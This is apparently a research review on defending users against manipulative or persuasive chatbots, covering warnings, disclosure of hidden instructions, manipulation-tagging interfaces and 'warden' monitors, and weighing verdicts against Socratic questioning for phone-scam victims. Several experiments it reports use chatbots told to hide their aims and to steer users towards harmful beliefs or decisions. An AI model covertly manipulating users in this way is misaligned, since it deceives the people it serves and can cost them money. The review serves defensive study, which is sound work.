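A warning can also come before the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. People read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, may have been prompted to persuade, and may present only one side. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to shift their view on a political issue, usually by arguing against it.

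The warning reduced the average change in attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60), which was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. Their attitudes moved 3.5 points less than the control group's, compared with 3.2 points less for those who saw only the general warning, so the extra information made no clear difference.

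Just telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do much less. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure chatbot users know this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and had been told to use facts and evidence and to conceal its aim.

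Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale without any label, 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and 6.3 points when people saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. At least 98 percent of each group knew that they had been talking to an AI, so the label alone gave them almost no new information. The instructions did add information, and the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments probably did too.

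The instructions included the chatbot's position, its method and an order to hide its aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Learning about the concealment may have caused much of the distrust. A dishonest company could also publish false instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Some of the reduction in both studies may reflect what people were willing to report. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may be reluctant to admit that it did. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment partly addresses this, because its measure of attitudes included choosing which of two charities would receive a $100 donation.

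In one version of the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products as "Sponsored", but this did not significantly reduce the steering, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Perhaps people saw little reason to resist, since a sponsored book can still be a good one. Participants the chatbot had steered didn't value their chosen books significantly less than other participants did.

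### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed disclosures on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

After the chatbot's third reply, people using the DISARM interface saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. If they clicked the tag, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a difference of about 0.50 SD.

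This reduction is probably larger than a real product would achieve. DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plan of tactics for each reply, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly agreed with two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

A monitor may not need to identify tactics so precisely. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a second AI model read users' conversations with a manipulative AI and privately advised them when it suspected manipulation. This "warden" was a weaker model than the manipulator and saw only the conversation. The 120 participants had to choose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decide which files a coding assistant could access. They made the decision the manipulative AI was steering them toward 65.4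 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent of the time with it. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden gave advice on how to respond as well as warnings, so participants may partly have replaced one AI's judgment with another's.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Whether people report manipulation is not a reliable sign of whether they resisted it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 80 percent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the median was zero in every group. The group with dismissible warnings followed fewer recommendations than the control group, but it flagged about as few messages and reported no more manipulation afterwards.

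Flagging is an imperfect measure of whether people recognized manipulation, especially in the groups with the dog. People may have seen no reason to flag a message the dog had already barked at. Some participants in the control group may not have known what counted as manipulation.

Other results suggest that recognizing a persuasive tactic often isn't enough to resist it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims of human experience more often than any other tactic, 14 percent of the time, but still followed 73 percent of the recommendations that came with those claims. Participants who scored higher on a test of distinguishing real news from fake flagged slightly more messages (a correlation of 0.19) but did not follow significantly fewer recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly identified that an assistant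 was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

If this pattern holds more widely, a course that teaches people to judge headlines could improve their scores without changing what they do in a conversation. But the correlations come from only 150 people, and the conversation may have affected their answers on the news test, which they took afterward.

The DISARM transcripts show how people respond when an interface points out the manipulation. In 40.5 percent of their messages, they carried on without resistance. They disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4 percent, for example by asking for evidence, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 percent. People who carried on without resistance in more of their messages tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). But people who already disagreed with the chatbot were probably also more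 inclined to argue, so the resistance itself may not have protected them.

DISARM lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and their intention to act on its advice by 0.52. Smith and colleagues conclude that awareness alone is a poor measure of protection. They suggest that interfaces could also help people ask for another perspective or leave the conversation.

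### Whether warnings also weaken sound advice

AI Watchdog's compliance figures cover only steered recommendations, so they can't show whether its warnings also discourage people from following sound ones. Some of the steered recommendations may also have been good, since a chatbot can flatter a user and still suggest a museum worth visiting.

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested the warden with honest assistants. When the warden was present, people were 8.6 points less likely to make the decision the honest assistant was helping them towards. In the hiring task, the warden misclassified ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes classified advice to seek the best average return as manipulation.

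Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. The table applies the averages from the experiment to 100 decisions.

| Share of assistants that are manipulative | Successful manipulations prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 4.3 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one assistant in five is manipulative. If manipulation could cost someone their savings, while a false alarm only makes them look for a second opinion, the warden is worth having even when manipulative assistants are much rarer. The 8.6-point figure may also overstate the harm, because people in the file task who heeded a false alarm usually offered the assistant narrower access instead of refusing altogether.

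The political experiments leave this question mostly open. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which suggests that it didn't make them suspicious of AI in general. But the researchers didn't test whether it also made accurate arguments less persuasive, and they note that the political issues they used typically have reasonable arguments on both sides. In the British experiment, the chatbot was instructed to rely on facts, and showing people those instructions halved its influence, so they presumably resisted some good arguments.

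Strong evidence may still persuade people despite a warning. Debunking dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people knew that the AI was meant to change their minds. Nobody has directly compared how the same warning affects responses to accurate and misleading arguments in these political conversations, so it isn't clear how much the warnings help people tell the difference.

### Resistance without help

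People received these warnings and disclosures during the conversation or just before it. None of the experiments then removed them and tested people against a new persuader weeks later, so it is unknown whether any of them is a long-term boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test. Their effect might also fade with repetition, as with accuracy prompts.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a skill. Some participants played a 15-minute game as a language model in training, in which they predicted words, imitated model answers, chose between possible replies and learned how such models produce persuasive messages. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then faced a chatbot without further help. It asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated purpose or recommended a hotel.

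The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 percent lower after the game (p = 0.045). It succeeded less often with both the charity request and the malicious one, so the researchers acknowledge that the game may build general resistance instead of discernment. The money was imaginary, participants met the chatbot in the same session as the game, and the game was not a Socratic dialogue.

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a Socratic tutor that debates flawed political arguments with the user. Suppose someone argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in a scandal. The tutor separates the claim from the evidence and from the unstated assumption that a friend's conduct reflects on the candidate. It asks for evidence if the user has given none, questions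 the assumption if it is unclear, and offers a counterargument once the user's case is complete. Twenty people used the tutor and rated it above ordinary chatbots, but the ratings don't measure whether they would notice such a flaw on their own.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes letting students experience an AI's flattery and errors under guidance, on the theory that being fooled once protects people better than hearing that it can happen. Komissarov's teaching observations fit this theory, but the paper describes it as untested.

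No published trial seems to have trained people with a Socratic assistant, taken it away and later exposed them to a persuader. Such a trial could randomly assign people to practise judging claims with a Socratic assistant, with an answer-giving assistant or without AI. Some weeks later, everyone would talk to chatbots that try to change their minds, half using sound arguments and half using misleading ones. In the British experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by 0.25 SD. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 250 people per group. A skill that people have to remember and apply weeks later might well have a smaller effect, which would require a larger trial.

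## Should an assistant withhold its verdict on a suspected scam?

People can also ask an assistant for help while someone is trying to persuade them. Suppose a man phones a woman and says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that a criminal has got into her account and that she has ten minutes to move her £10,000 savings to a "safe account". While he talks, she describes the call to an AI assistant and asks whether it is real.

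Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a caller who claims to be from her bank and wants her to move her savings to a "safe account". An answer-giving assistant would tell her that this is almost certainly a scam, because banks don't ask customers to do this. It would tell her to hang up and ring the number on her card. A Socratic assistant would ask how she knows who is calling and why a bank would need her to move the money herself. Someone who learned to ask these questions might be safer for years. But she didn't ask to be taught, and she may lose her savings while she thinks about the questions.

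### The caller controls the clock

In Britain, this crime is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim authorises the payment. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts APP losses at £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22 percent on a year earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026), 43 percent of victims pay within an hour, although a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. An assistant would have time to ask many questions during a two-month romance scam, but not during the bank call.

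A scammer can also supply convincing answers to the questions an assistant might ask. *The Psychology of Scams*, a study by the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on interviews with 20 victims. One, referred to as Ruth, lost £9,000 to a man who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. When she asked how she could know he wasn't a fraudster, he praised the question and listed her recent transactions, which convinced her. If an assistant had then asked Ruth how she knew he was from the bank, she could have pointed to those transactions.

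Many of the victims in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of people's emotions during scams, were already stressed, tired or distracted when the scammer contacted them. The study suggests reassuring frightened targets and pointing out signs that they are probably facing a scam and are in no real danger, which is closer to giving a verdict than to asking a question. But fear isn't always the problem. One victim, Ruth, said she felt calm because the caller was reassuring and seemed to have everything under control.

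The customer also has to read the assistant's messages while the caller is talking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people ignored warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task. A series of questions would take more of her attention than one clear instruction.

### Expected losses under a verdict and under questions

The two policies can be compared by their expected cost to the customer:

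Expected cost = *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fD* − *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the request is a scam, *m* is the chance that she pays if it is, and *L* is the money at stake. *f* is the chance that she rejects a genuine request, and *D* is the harm to her if she does. *G* is the value of any skill she gains for later cases.

All the numbers below are invented. People wrongly reject 20 percent of genuine requests when the assistant gives a verdict and 10 percent when it asks questions instead. The verdict teaches them nothing, while the questions teach a skill worth £100, the same as a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing another £10,000.

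| | Bank call, ten minutes to decide | Investment offer, a week to decide | Small purchase, no deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of a scam | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Money at stake | £10,000 | £10,000 | £20 |
| Cost of rejecting a genuine request | £50 | £1,000 | £10 |
| Chance of paying a scammer after a verdict | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of paying a scammer after questions | 25% | 12% | 12% |
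| Expected cost with a verdict | £901 | £600 | £2 |
| Expected cost with questions | £2,151 | £550 | −£99 |

For the bank call, giving the verdict costs £900 (0.9 × 0.10 × £10,000) in money lost to scammers, plus £1 for false alarms. Asking questions costs £2,250 lost to scammers, and the skill they teach makes up for little of that. Questions are slightly better for the investment offer, where she has time to think and a false alarm could make her miss a good opportunity. They are clearly better for the small purchase, because a mistake costs little and the skill may protect much larger sums later.

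With the other numbers unchanged, asking questions would be the better policy for the bank call only if fewer than about 7 percent of such calls were scams, if it led to no more than about one extra victim in 100, or if the skill were worth at least £1,350. To be worth that much, the skill would have to cut her chance of losing another £10,000 by at least 13.5 percentage points. One conversation is unlikely to do that. The Socratic chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested left no measurable advantage after a week.

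This kind of skill may still be valuable if people can learn it. *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2026) reports a survey of almost 3,000 Irish adults in which greater fraud literacy was associated with lower predicted exposure to fraud. But risky online behaviour was the strongest predictor, and a survey can't show that teaching people about fraud would protect them.

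Britain has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of APP fraud since October 2024, and its payments regulator, the PSR, reports that victims recovered 88 percent of the money lost over the next 18 months. In an independent review published by the PSR, the reimbursement rate for all claims was 65 percent. If the customer could expect to recover 88 percent of any present or future loss, the bank call would cost her about £109 if the assistant gave a verdict and £259 if it asked questions. The verdict would still cost her less, and payment firms would have to cover most of the loss.

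### Warnings, ways out and delays

Verdicts can fail too. When the bank's fraud warning appeared on Ruth's screen, the caller had already told her to expect it and how to get past it. In another case, a bank cashier asked a woman whether the payment request was genuine, but the question failed because she was sure the request came from her daughter. Which? interviewed only victims, so these cases can't show how many people a warning or question saved.

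A warning that fails to stop a scam can later hurt the victim's chances of a refund. Which? has reported that banks refused refunds to people, saying they had "ignored" fraud warnings. Under the newer reimbursement rules, however, firms rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

Many bank warnings are also too general to count as verdicts. According to BioCatch, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, the PSR now expects a bank's intervention to address the specific payment and make clear that the recipient is probably a fraudster, rather than only mention that scams exist.

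*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings in a simulated banking app. Nearly 9,000 British adults each completed three payment tasks, one of them fraudulent. With an ordinary app, which already included some warnings, 22 percent paid the fraudster. Messages that stressed the possible loss reduced this to about 18 percent. Prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank reduced it to 10 percent, and the same buttons with warnings only on risky payments reduced it to 4 percent.

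The scenario most like the bank call was a false demand for overdue tax. Messages about loss had no effect in this scenario, while the buttons with targeted warnings cut fraudulent payments from 17 to 3 percent. This suggests the assistant should tell the customer what to do as well as what it thinks. But the participants knew some requests might be fraudulent, and no caller was telling them which button to press.

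The most effective design also reduced legitimate payments from 57 to 50 percent. At the rates in the experiment, a bank that used it on 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent, would prevent about two frauds and deter about 700 genuine payments. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the PSR, therefore recommends saving warnings for risky payments, partly because people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. This is less of a problem for an assistant, because people consult it when they already suspect something.

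A bank can also stop a caller from dictating when a payment is made. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, explains rules that let payment firms delay a payment for up to four business days. The firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. The delay may last only as long as the firm needs to contact the payer or others and decide whether to make the payment.

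The rules let the firm hold back the customer's money for a while, but it normally has to tell her about the delay and why it is suspicious. It may also use the time to talk her out of paying by another route. Respondents to the FCA's consultation had pointed out that a customer who trusts the fraudster may turn to another bank.

Victims told CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation, that a 24-hour delay could have prevented about half of the scams it documented. They were guessing in hindsight, and an assistant can't count on a delay. The British rules allow banks to delay payments but don't require them to, and most chatbots can't stop a transfer.

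### Withholding information for someone's own good

Even if the questions did the customer no harm, she could object that she asked for information and the assistant kept it from her for her own improvement. Philosophers call this kind of withholding epistemic paternalism. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in a 1991 article that defends some instances of it. For example, judges may keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors, who might otherwise give it too much weight and reach the wrong verdict.

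Goldman's example gives a Socratic assistant little support. The judge withholds evidence so that jurors will decide the present case more accurately, whereas an assistant that withholds its verdict makes the customer more likely to misjudge the present case, in the hope that she will judge later ones better. Jurors have also taken on a public duty, while the customer is trying to protect her own money.

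Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, describes it as interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve what they know or how they judge. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such interference is justified if it meets two conditions. The epistemic reasons for interfering must not conflict with other reasons, such as people's welfare, and the evidence must make it highly likely that the interference improves some people's judgment without making anyone's worse. In the bank call, withholding the verdict to teach her conflicts with protecting her money, and the evidence that she would learn is weak. Practice questions on old scams are much more likely to meet both conditions.

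In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, others should warn him and let him decide. The customer doesn't want to give her savings to a thief either, and warning her takes only one sentence, so Mill's argument supports telling her. It may also support a bank that holds her payment until it has explained the danger.

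Supporters of Socratic assistants might reply that boosts respect autonomy because they strengthen people's competence instead of steering their choices. But by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's definition, a boost must be transparent so that people can decline it. An assistant that answers her question with more questions, without telling her she can have its opinion, doesn't meet this requirement. Offering her the choice mostly removes this objection, although choosing still takes some of her ten minutes.

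### Errors, consent and the scammer's script

Giving a verdict can also be paternalistic. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a scam but says "this is definitely a scam" because it expects a firm answer to protect the user. It is then hiding its uncertainty from the user for their own good. A more honest verdict would include how sure the assistant is and why.

Assistants also make mistakes, which is a better argument for leaving some of the judgment to her. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on excerpts from Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor, and on an equal number of legitimate conversations in which a police officer issued a summons. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed almost no scams but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the legitimate conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly flagged about two-thirds.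 A much smaller model trained on such calls missed about 2 percent of the scams and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the legitimate conversations, though it might do worse on an unfamiliar scam. Newer general models probably do better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Some phones already monitor calls for scams. In 2024, Google announced a feature for its Pixel phones that analyses calls on the device and alerts the user to a likely scam during the conversation. A detector like this doesn't depend on the customer's account of the call, which matters because a caller may tell her what to say. But it can also miss a scam, and the false reassurance could cost her all her savings.

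Her best protection against either kind of error is to hang up and ring the number on her card. This keeps her money safe if the caller is a fraudster and takes only a few minutes if he works for the bank. Calling back is also a check in Trattner's sense, since she tests the caller's claim herself, and she can do it next time without an assistant. The assistant can therefore give its verdict and still leave her a useful check to do herself.

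A customer who wants coaching might choose a setting in advance that makes the assistant ask questions first, except when someone is pressing her to send money. The exception matters because consent given on a calm day is a weak reason to withhold a warning in an emergency. She could also practise on simulated scams. In *ImmuniFraug* (2026), undergraduates practised with simulated scammers that adapted to their replies, and some described how hard it was to escape once they had become involved. Advice learned beforehand may still fail when the scammer poses as the organisation that gave it. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* raises this possibility about warnings from banks.

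A well-chosen question might also work faster than an argument because it interrupts the caller's script. "Has he told you to keep this call secret?" takes a few seconds to answer and draws attention to a request a real bank wouldn't make. Another young woman in the Which? interviews sent her sister out of the room because a caller posing as her bank said the matter was private.

Kim and colleagues tested a related idea, predicting what the scammer would say next. They had 98 people listen to a simulated call from a scammer posing as a prosecutor and rate their suspicion at five stages. One group received predictions throughout, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third received no help. When the caller asked for this information, average suspicion was 6.27 with predictions, 6.00 with the single warning and 5.23 without help. At the last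 stage, the averages were 5.73, 5.63 and 4.43.

The researchers conclude that predictions raise suspicion more than a single warning does. But by a rough calculation, the differences between those two groups at these stages could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence that some help is better than none. Participants also knew that the call might be a scam, and nobody asked them to pay. AI Watchdog had similar results. A plain warning reduced compliance, and requiring people to write a reply had no clear added benefit.

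Scammers can also use predictions to gain trust. Ruth's caller always knew which screen would come up next, which made him seem more like a bank employee. If an assistant had told her beforehand that he would talk her past a warning, she might have taken his accuracy as a sign of a scam instead.

### A verdict first and a lesson afterwards

An assistant could give the customer its verdict during the call and offer to teach her once her money is safe. If she learned half as much from a later lesson as from questions during the call, the expected cost of this policy would be £851 for the bank call, lower than for either of the other policies, and £550 for the investment offer, the same as for questions alone.

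The lesson should have her judge new messages as well as explain why the call was a scam. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned more from explained feedback on their own answers than from an AI's recommendations. The next day, the assistant could show her a text message about an unpaid delivery fee, ask her whether it is genuine, and then tell her whether she was right and why. It should include some genuine messages so that she doesn't learn to reject everything. Many people would probably skip a lesson once the danger had passed, which would reduce its average benefit.

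None of the scam studies described here tested this sequence. Gulesci (2024) registered a trial that comes closer than most, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*. It was designed to compare general fraud tips, tips about the specific scam and a visual warning with an ordinary payment app, using 3,000 participants and both legitimate and fraudulent payments. But the tips were to appear just before people confirmed a payment, and the registration lists no delayed test without them.

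To test the compromise, researchers could expose people to a simulated scam call, give everyone the verdict, and randomly offer half of them a lesson the next day. Some weeks later, with no assistant available, some people in each group would receive another simulated scam call and the rest would receive a genuine request. If 20 percent of the group without the lesson paid the second scammer, compared with 15 percent of the group offered it, the researchers would need about 900 people per group facing the scam to detect the difference reliably.
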